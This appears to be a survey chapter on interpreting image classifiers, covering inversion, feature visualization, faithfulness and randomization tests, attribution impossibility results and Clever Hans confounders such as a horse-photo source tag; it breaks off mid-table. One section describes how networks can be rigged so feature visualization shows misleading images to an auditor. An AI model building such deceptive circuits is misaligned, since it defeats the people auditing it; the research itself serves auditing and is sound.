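### Inversion: what a layer keeps and discards

Inversion uses the same search to match a complete set of activations instead of maximizing one of them. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) recorded a layer's activations Φ₀ for a photograph, started from noise and looked for an image x that minimized

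‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

Φ(x) is the list of activations for the new image, and R is a regularizer such as total variation. If images with different details produce the same activations, the layer has discarded those details.

The toy classifier's hidden layer outputs (0.4, 0) for the untagged object. The first number fixes x1 at 0.9, but the second only shows that x2 is between 0 and 0.25, so the output doesn't distinguish no tag from a faint one. Adding a norm penalty would set x2 to 0, and the reconstruction would then lack a faint tag because of the penalty rather than the activations.

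Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every stage of a network similar to AlexNet. The first few layers retained almost the whole image. Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers were photographic and recognizable, though blurrier for deeper layers. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers near the end contained similar parts in different arrangements. For a flamingo, reconstructions from the last layers showed copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes. These layers therefore kept much of the information about which parts were present but lost much of the information about their arrangement.

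The reconstructions from the 1,000 class scores matched the original scores closely, with an average error of 8.5% of the typical distance between two photographs' scores. Reducing the penalty to a hundredth of its strength lowered the error to 5.3%, but with very weak penalties the images barely resembled photographs. A close match in scores therefore doesn't guarantee that a reconstruction looks like the original.

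FAU concludes that anyone who has the network and an image's activations from a middle layer may be able to reconstruct the image. This is a privacy risk for proposals to anonymize images by storing only those activations.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images from the first network's representations. It recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities, which shows that the probabilities contain more than a label. But the second network also learned which colours and shapes are common, so it could fill in some missing details from its training images.

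Inversion has the same limit as activation maps when used to find confounders. A tag visible in a reconstruction is present in the layer, but later layers may not use it.

### Large vision models in 2025 and 2026

The standard recipes work poorly on many newer networks. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tested two of these recipes on large vision transformers and on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. One was the wave-based recipe from *Feature Visualization*, and the other was MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of photographs and optimizes only how the waves line up. Both tended to fill the image with repeated, hard-to-recognize fragments.

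VITAL optimizes an image to match the activations of real photographs instead of maximizing a score. For each channel, it sorts the activations from the synthetic image and from the reference photographs, then reduces the differences between values of the same rank. Suppose a channel's activations at four positions are 0, 0, 1 and 5 for a photograph and 4, 5, 5 and 5 for a repetitive image. Matching the sorted values removes most of the repeated fragments but does not determine where the remaining one appears.

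The transformer ViT-L-16 assigned the intended class to 44% of the images MACO created from it and 99.8% of VITAL's. CLIP, which was not used to create the images, recognized 4% of MACO's and 68% of VITAL's. The 58 participants in a study also described VITAL's images more accurately.

These results show that VITAL's images are much easier to recognize, although CLIP's score may partly reflect how typical a picture looks, since CLIP recognized only 65% of the real photographs, less than for VITAL's images. The results are weaker evidence about what the network uses, because the reference photographs act as a strong prior. If most of them contain a tag, matching their activations could reproduce the tag even if it has no effect on the class score. Görgün and colleagues recognize this problem for units inside the network, where grass might appear in the image for a unit that detects beaks.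 They reduce it by weighting activations with layer-wise relevance propagation.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained recognizable images from CLIP without a generator or reference photographs. They searched for an image that matched a text description and built it as a sum of layers with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels. A change to a coarse layer affects many pixels at once, so it helps only if those pixels need to change in the same direction. This favours broad shapes over noise. The method worked poorly with some CLIP models for no obvious reason.

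Fort and Whitaker also had to discourage writing, because otherwise the search tended to produce images with the description written in them. This was evidence that CLIP treats a written name as a sign of the thing it names. Suppressing the text made the pictures more attractive but removed a clue useful for finding confounders.

Other researchers have combined synthesis with sparse autoencoders. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained one set of features for three vision transformers, then used MACO to synthesize an image of the same feature for each network, which lets viewers compare how the networks represent a concept. Many studies still rely on real images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) illustrated features with the image patches that activated them most, and found a feature for watermarks, a plausible confounder.

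Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, edit a photograph's activations instead of starting from noise. If z is the strength of a feature in an image patch and w is the pattern of activations that the feature adds, they replace the patch's activations h with

h′ = h + (γ − 1) × z × w

Setting γ to 1 leaves the feature unchanged, 0 removes it and 2 doubles it. The remaining layer of the network processes the result, and a separately trained decoder turns that layer's output back into an image. Comparing images for different values of γ can show whether a feature represents, for example, the presence of a pattern or its density.

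To test these images as explanations, Gu and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5.6-Terra which of two new photographs would activate a feature more, a task where chance accuracy is 50%. For DINOv3 features on a collection of bird photographs, accuracy was 66.3% when the model was given only the photographs that activated the feature most. Adding the edited images raised it to 68.2%, while adding photographs with low activations raised it to 73.0%. Using all three gave 74.8%. On ImageNet, adding the edited images to both sets of photographs slightly lowered accuracy, from 76.9% to 76.2%. The edited images therefore helped a little with fine distinctions between birds, but photographs with low activations helped more.

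## Whether the picture shows what the network uses

A map can help find confounders only if its highlights depend on what the network computes, and not just on what the photograph contains. A map that outlines a dog looks like a good explanation for the label "dog", but a simple edge detector, which needs no training or labels, would outline the dog too.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A map is plausible if it matches what a person expects the network to use, and faithful if it matches what the network computes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) requires a faithful map to highlight every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

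The toy classifier relies on the object's tag, so a map that highlights the tag is faithful but implausible. A map that highlights the object itself is plausible but unfaithful, and *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that tests that score a map by where it highlights can reward it.

Position tests can also be too easy. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell inside the box around the object in every image for three of the eight networks. On the same three networks, the share of the map's total brightness that fell inside the object's exact outline was between 0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a random map.

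In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) doubt that full faithfulness is possible, arguing that a perfectly faithful explanation of an opaque network would be equivalent to the network itself. That is true of an explanation meant to replace the whole network, but a map can be exact about something narrower. For example, the values of a class activation map add up to the class score. Researchers therefore have to decide what a map is supposed to show before they test it.

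### Randomizing weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a way to test maps without knowing what the correct map looks like. A network stores what it has learned in its weights. If a map stays the same after someone destroys the weights, it cannot show what the network learned. Their main test had four steps:

1. Compute a map for the trained network.
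2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Repeat this for the layer below, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They applied the test in 17 stages to Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and also applied it to smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. This network had learned no real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

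Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels in two pictures when ranked by attribution. It equals 1 if the orders are the same and is near 0 if they are unrelated. They computed it both with the signs of the attributions and with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure based on the directions of edges.

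| Method | Effect of randomizing the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed substantially | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changed | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | The signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Mixed |

The mixed result depends on how the map treats signs. Suppose three pixels have attributions of 4, −3 and 1, and randomization changes them to −4, 3 and 1. Ranking the pixels by absolute value gives the same order before and after, so the rank correlation is 1, but ranking them by signed value reverses the order and gives −1. For integrated gradients on Inception v3, the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the map several stages later.

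The bird remains visible because these methods multiply the input by something like a gradient. So with a black baseline, a bright digit on a black background will appear in the map whatever the weights are.

Convolution can also reveal edges without training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Nine filter positions cover each pixel, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the weights that multiply it at the positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform region, the same positions are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, different positions are active, so the gradient changes even if the filter is random.

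In the test with shuffled labels, the maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM clearly changed. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, and integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that an analyst could mistake such maps for those of a properly trained network.

### Objections to the randomization tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the choice of images had confounded the test. If a digit is the only thing in an image, highlighting it may be correct for the trained network, but an untrained network may also respond most to the digit. The two networks' maps would then be similar even if the method were faithful to both.

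They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from an untrained network's map. In one, each image combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to a digit and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In the examples they show, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and the maps of untrained networks looked different.

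These results refute the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network. However, they are example maps judged by eye, and they don't solve the problem for ordinary photographs. If a trained network and a random one produce nearly the same map of a single centred object, the viewer still can't tell from that map what the trained network learned.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the randomization test with a test that blurs the 30 regions a map ranks highest and measures how far the class probability falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly on the randomization test but clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients on the blurring test. Binder and colleagues attribute this difference to two features of the randomization test.

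The first is that it rewards noise. SSIM multiplies a comparison of average brightness by

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where A and B are patches from the two maps and C is a small constant. Random noise has a covariance of about zero with any other map, so the ratio is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that produced nothing but fresh noise would therefore score extremely well. Gradient maps are often noisy, which could explain part of their good result.

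The second is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a lake, no set of upper layers can use it, and a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomization. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, the chance that random weights make the weaker group contribute more is at most about 3%, according to a theorem by Binder and colleagues.

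Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. After a single layer of ResNet-34 was randomized, its class scores were still correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should change only partly.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map must depend on the weights, but they recommend using the randomization test only to check for this, not to rank the methods that pass. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a new transformer changed greatly after randomization. This shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that the original maps highlighted the right regions.

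### Feature visualizations that bypass normal processing

Synthetic images raise a different problem, because a unit may respond to them through other parts of the network than it uses for photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this happens by design. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and trained a detector E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With a very large constant k, the circuit works like this:

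B = ReLU(D − k × E)

C = ReLU(F − k × (1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A responds to feathers. For a synthetic image, C is zero and A responds to doughnuts. An optimizer that starts from noise only produces images that the circuit treats as synthetic, so it draws a doughnut even though A detects feathers in every photograph. The researchers added such circuits to the whole last layer of an Inception network, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

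A second trick needed no detector. Synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added units that stay inactive below the level synthetic images reach. Feature visualization then produced almost the same picture for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50, and the network's accuracy did not change. An auditor who receives a network from a company that wants to hide something therefore cannot rely on feature visualization alone.

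Most developers are not trying to deceive themselves, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception network. For each class, they compared the activations caused by its synthetic image with those caused by real photographs. On their similarity scale, 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

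This is good evidence that the network processes these images unusually. Some difference in early layers is harmless, since a synthetic cat need not have the colours and textures of a real one, but the difference extended into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. The experiment covered only one network and one method, from the Distill article *Feature Visualization*, so newer methods such as VITAL need to be tested separately.

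Suppose a viewer knows exactly which inputs give a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for a general neural network, this information cannot guarantee a better prediction of the unit's activation on other inputs than guessing the midpoint. It cannot even guarantee that the viewer can tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

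For example, two units might both output 0 when a tag is invisible and 1 when it is fully visible. One reaches 0.9 as soon as the tag is 10% visible, while the other stays below 0.1 until it is 90% visible. Their feature visualizations are identical, but when the tag is half visible, one unit is almost fully active and the other almost inactive. So even if we know that a unit's activation always rises with its inputs, we can't predict that activation from its visualization. The proof also covers convex functions.

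The theorem concerns guarantees for every possible function, so it does not show how often a viewer would be wrong about real networks. A successful search still shows that the image it found strongly activates the unit. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to generate hypotheses and testing them with other methods.

### What complete attributions cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for attribution methods that are complete and linear. Complete attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations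 of the other features.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would change if one feature changed within a limited range around its present value. It makes two assumptions:

- The baseline lies at least partly outside that range. A black image usually does.
- The model could be any of a rich set of functions, including functions made of straight pieces. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

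Suppose the user tries to decide from the attribution alone whether the model has one kind of behaviour or another, such as ignoring the feature or depending on it. Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of recognizing the first kind and sensitivity the guaranteed chance of recognizing the second. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 50% for both, which already reaches this limit. The attribution therefore guarantees nothing better than guessing.

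A model with a single input x, the visibility of a tag, shows why. The present value of x is 0.5 and its baseline is 0. By completeness, the attribution must equal the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0, however the score behaves near 0.5.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Attribution | Gradient at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rises to 1 by x = 0.25, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
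| Rises to 1.5 by x = 0.25, then falls | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −2 |
| Falls to −0.5 by x = 0.25, then rises | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |

The first three models have the same attribution, but making the tag slightly more visible raises one model's score, leaves another's unchanged and lowers the third's. The fourth model has zero attribution, although its score is sensitive to the tag. The gradient is correct for all four models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always is for sufficiently small changes.

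The attribution still correctly gives how much the score would fall if the tag disappeared. The result therefore counts most against using integrated gradients to predict the effect of a moderate change. When several features interact, however, completeness does not guarantee that a feature's attribution equals the effect of removing it.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests covered only single pixels, though, while someone looking for a tag needs to know about a whole region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments do not measure how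 well the methods work on such groups.

The user can still test a feature directly by changing it and running the network again. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in one pixel can alter the output by more than 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials give at least a 92% chance of finding such an effect. With ten pixels that vary independently, it takes about 20,000 trials to get a chance above 90%. Because the number of trials rises so quickly, it helps to ask a narrow question, such as what happens when the whole tag disappears.

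*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features carry overlapping information. For instance, if two tags always appear together, one network may use the left tag while an equally accurate network uses the right. A ranking that stays the same for both networks misrepresents at least one of them.

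### Removing what the map highlights

Deletion tests remove parts of an image in the order a map ranks them and record the class probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so the area under the curve should be small. Insertion tests start from an empty image and restore the highest-ranked parts first, so a larger area is better.

In the toy example with the tagged object, removing the tag first lowers the probability from 92% to 35%, and then removing the object lowers it to 27%. The area under this curve is 0.47. Removing the object first lowers the probability only to 88%, and then removing the tag lowers it to 27%, which gives an area of 0.74. The map that ranks the tag first rightly scores better because its area is lower, even though the other map looks more sensible.

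As with occlusion, the main flaw is that the edited images are unlike anything in the training data. Poolpol and colleagues measured how much this matters for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as healthy, benign or malignant. They removed patches in four ways, three of which replaced the patch with a fixed intensity. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the transformer's attention computation, so it needed no replacement. Gradient attention rollout, one of the methods they tested, combines attention weights across layers and uses gradients to relate them to a class. The table shows deletion areas, where lower is better.

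| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Image's lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, a random order did almost as well as the best maps. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so it probably disrupted the network wherever it appeared. With attention masking, both methods were clearly better than random. The confidence intervals of the two methods overlap for every replacement, so the differences are too small to rank them. The study also used only one classifier, with an accuracy of 57%.

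*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that deletion and insertion also ranked the methods differently, and that insertion tended to favour broader maps. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that neither test checks whether a map distinguishes one class from a similar one.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such disagreements need not come from measurement error. It compares sufficiency (whether the highlighted part alone preserves the output) with comprehensiveness (whether removing that part lowers the output). A classifier might, for example, output 0.8 if at least one of two tags is visible, and add 0.1 if the object is visible. For an image with both tags and the object, the output would be 0.9.

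| Highlighted part | Fall when only this part remains (lower is better) | Fall when this part is removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Left tag | 0.1 | 0 |
| Object | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The map of the left tag scores better on sufficiency, and the map of the object scores better on comprehensiveness. Both scores are exact, but they measure different things. Sufficiency is more useful here for finding confounders, because it shows that a tag alone can produce nearly the whole output.

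Some newer methods, including those in *Learn to Rank* (2026) and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), optimize these scores directly. A high score on the same test is weak evidence that such a method is faithful, because it may have learned whatever raises the score. *Learn to Rank* therefore adds other tests, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* repeats its evaluation with different ways of removing pixels.

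### Retraining and planted answers

Retraining is one way to deal with unfamiliar images. In the ROAR benchmark, Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from the images and trained a new network on the altered images. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the new network could not get from the remaining ones. Poolpol and colleagues note that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings on this test.

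But the retrained network is different from the one that produced the maps. If the original network relied on the left of two tags, a faithful map would highlight that tag. Once ROAR removed it, the retrained network could learn to use the right tag and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would give the faithful map a poor score. Removing pixels can also leave information behind, since grey pixels that exactly cover a dog still show its silhouette.

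ROAD, a later test, avoids retraining and replaces the removed pixels with less conspicuous values. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) calls this noisy linear imputation, which estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings and adds noise. The filled images are more natural than images with grey holes, but they are still artificial, and the estimates can preserve a confounder that extends beyond the removed pixels. Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD for their faithfulness scores.

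Another approach is to test maps on images made so that researchers know which part determines the label. Yona and Greenfeld, for example, pair photographs so that only one of the two determines the label. CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds are larger benchmarks with synthetic images. Researchers using such data don't have to judge a map by its appearance, and the part that determines the label can be a confounder as well as an object.

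These tests are limited because the designer knows what determines the label, but not necessarily what the network uses. A network trained to recognize an espresso might use only the rim of the cup. A map that highlights the rim would be faithful, but it would score poorly if the test counted the whole cup as the correct answer. High accuracy makes it more likely that the network uses the planted feature, and changing only that feature can confirm it. Even then, a method that finds one obvious object in a simple image may miss faint, scattered cues such as compression traces. These tests also don't measure whether people notice a planted confounder.

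### Which methods pass in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations do not support a single ranking of these methods. Grad-CAM passed the randomization test in 2018 and was one of the two best class-specific methods in Poolpol and colleagues' 2026 study, but it located objects poorly on EfficientViT. Guided backpropagation has no such recent support, and its failures on ordinary photographs are still a good reason not to use it alone.

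Results for attention rollout, the version without gradients, depend heavily on the test. Nishankar and colleagues found that, on a standard vision transformer, its maps changed least under small changes to the image, but its brightest pixel fell inside the object's box in 64% of images, little better than a random point. In *What Helps---and What Hurts*, its patch-removal score on ImageNet was 0.27, well below those of the other three methods.

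Part of that gap may arise because attention rollout produces the same map for every class. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than attention rollout's 0.413. Its advantage on their scans therefore depended on its ability to separate the classes.

Nishankar and colleagues also tried faithfulness correlation, which checks whether changing pixels with higher attributions changes the output more. It hardly distinguished the 13 methods, at least with the settings they used. A developer choosing a method should therefore test it on the network it will explain, compare it with a random map, and repeat the test with more than one way of removing pixels.

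## Confounders that visualization found and missed

Researchers have used maps to find several confounders that nobody had planted, but they can't count the ones that every viewer missed. Experiments with planted confounders give a better idea of these failures.

### A source tag in photographs of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher-vector model, an older design that summarizes the brightness patterns in the whole image and in seven parts of it, then passes the summary to a linear classifier.

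The deep network and the Fisher-vector model did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images with the object above images without it. In maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector model's map was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small line of text naming the photograph's source. About 20% of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. The case has become a standard example in writing about deep networks, although the deep network in this comparison did not rely on the tag.

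Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited images to test the explanation. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher-vector model no longer recognized the horse, but the deep network's output hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow in an image. The Fisher-vector model correctly found no horse, but detected one after they added the tag.

Removing the tag showed that the model's answer for that photograph depended on it, and pasting the tag into an image without a horse showed that it could still produce the answer "horse". Both edits changed only the suspected feature, so they are stronger evidence than the map. They do not show how much of the model's accuracy came from the tag, since about four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag.

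Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the classifiers. The Fisher-vector model has separate weights for each part of the image, so it can easily learn a tag that always appears in the same corner. The deep network had already learned about similar animals from ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses. A deep network trained only on the PASCAL photographs might have learned the tag too, so the comparison is weak evidence that deep networks in general resist confounders.

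The researchers also measured reliance on the background across whole classes. For each image, they divided the average positive relevance of the pixels outside the object's box by the average inside it. A ratio of 2 means that a background pixel contributed, on average, twice as much as an object pixel. In most classes, the ratio was much lower for the deep network than for the Fisher-vector model. For boats, the Fisher-vector model relied mainly on water, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Nobody has to look at the maps to compute the ratio, but it requires a box around every object and doesn't distinguish useful context from a confounder.

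### Sorting the maps by computer

Looking at maps one by one is slow, and a viewer may never reach the images that matter. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are and group them by spectral clustering.
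4. Use the eigenvalues, numbers that the clustering produces, to judge whether the groups are well separated.
5. Show the groups to a person, who decides what the maps in each one have in common.

Delzer and Bender describe a common way to do the clustering. The similarity of maps h_i and h_j is

s_ij = exp( −‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ² )

where σ controls how quickly similarity falls as the maps diverge. If S is the table of all similarities and D contains each map's total similarity to the others, the eigenvalues come from the matrix

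L = I − D⁻¹S

where I is the identity matrix. The number of eigenvalues before the first large jump suggests the number of groups. For example, suppose two maps highlight a tag and two highlight a horse. Maps of the same kind have a similarity of 1, maps of different kinds have a similarity of 0.1, and the calculation leaves out each map's similarity to itself. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The jump after the second value suggests two groups. If all four maps were equally similar, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33, which suggests one.

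SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher-vector model's maps for horses. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also exposed a confounder in the deep network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had resized each photograph and filled the empty strips by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes, this usually produced strips of plain blue sky. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted these strips, and filling them differently strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this confounder when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand.

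The padding is better evidence for visualization than the horse tag, because it confounded a deep network and careful viewers had overlooked it. Searching the original photographs could not have revealed it, since the strips only appeared when the researchers prepared the images for the network.

### Confounders in pretrained networks

Many developers now train a small classifier on top of a large pretrained network, so a fault in the pretrained network can affect every classifier that uses it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues studied this with PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images. They trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 from PubMedCLIP's output, using 2,597 chest X-rays from the NIH, none showing COVID-19, and 535 from a public collection on GitHub.

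Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on patients with and without COVID-19, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH X-ray correctly. On the GitHub X-rays, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of patients without the disease. These figures imply that it detected about 90% of the COVID-19 cases, so most of its errors were false alarms.

To investigate the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, an extension of relevance propagation. It takes two images that a network represents as similar and divides the similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each image. For two pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients, much of the similarity came from writing on the images. This is a plausible explanation for the false alarms, because a classifier that relied on writing would be poor at separating sick from healthy patients within the GitHub collection.

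Comparing accuracy between the two sources had already exposed the fault without visualization, but that comparison requires a record of each X-ray's source. BiLRP needed neither the source nor the diagnosis, and it pointed to a specific feature that developers could test.

Kauffmann and colleagues found similar behaviour in general-purpose networks. CLIP represented two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the lower left corner. When the researchers trained a classifier on CLIP's output to distinguish eight kinds of truck, adding a logo to every image reduced its accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%, so the classifier did not depend on the logo for most of its answers.

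SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two networks pretrained without labels, responded mostly to the people in photographs of fish. When the test included only photographs with people and the classes were equally common, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the reliance on such features partly to the pretraining tasks. CLIP learns to match images with text, so writing in an image is often useful. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognize when two crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle is often enough to identify the match.

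Kauffmann and colleagues also examined D2Neighbors, which is a simple program rather than a deep network. It detects manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph with the most similar photographs of intact products. Its relevance maps mostly highlighted real defects, but some relevance fell on the background. The researchers then represented each image as a sum of waves and calculated the relevance of coarse and fine patterns separately. Most of the background's contribution came from the finest patterns, which people can barely see.

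These patterns depend on how software shrinks the photographs. Switching to a resizing method that smooths out these patterns raised the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed from 4% to 26%, even though it improved the image quality. PatchCore, a detector built on a deep network, also lost accuracy. A map of coarse and fine patterns suggested exactly what to change in the test, while a map of pixels would have revealed little of this problem.

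### Planted confounders and 200 viewers

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges successes such as the horse tag and DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's study of shortcuts in COVID-19 detection from X-rays, but argues that explanations have often worked when researchers already knew or suspected the confounder. Its experiments test how well explanations work when nobody suspects the confounder.

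They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify ten dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a confounder to the images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the confounder, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to that class and measured the share of predictions that switched to it. They counted a network as faulty if the share exceeded 85% and as sound if it was below 10% for every confounder and class.

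They tested four attribution methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The table shows the range of average similarity scores (SSIM) across these methods and the three tasks. A score of 1 means two maps are identical.

| Comparison | Desirable result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a confounded image, and a mask showing only the confounder | High | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
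| Faulty and sound networks' maps of an image without the confounder | Low | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps of a confounded image | Low | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |

The first row applies to a viewer who knows where to look. The maps highlighted the tag fairly well but not the blur. Guided backpropagation scored highest for the tag in all three tasks, despite doing poorly in randomization tests.

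The second row covers a viewer who sees only images without the confounder. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these maps would not reveal an unknown tag. Likewise, the toy classifier's gradient map for the untagged object gives no sign of the tag. For three of the four methods, the scores for the tag were fairly low, between 0.32 and 0.42, so the faulty networks' maps did look different. But a difference is useful only if the viewer has a sound network's map for comparison and knows how much two sound networks' maps normally differ.

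The third row shows the risk of false alarms. A sound network's map should not highlight a tag that the network ignores, but these maps often did. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's map matched the tag slightly better for sound networks (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the network relies on the tag.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend for use) to 5 (definitely would). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group knew that the networks might rely on confounders and the other did not. Participants saw only the predictions, or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation:

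- SmoothGrad maps.
- Concept scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept. The user supplies example images of the concept, such as a tag, and a linear classifier finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them from other images.
- The training images that most influenced the prediction.

The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, uninformed | Faulty network, uninformed | Sound network, informed | Faulty network, informed |
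|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
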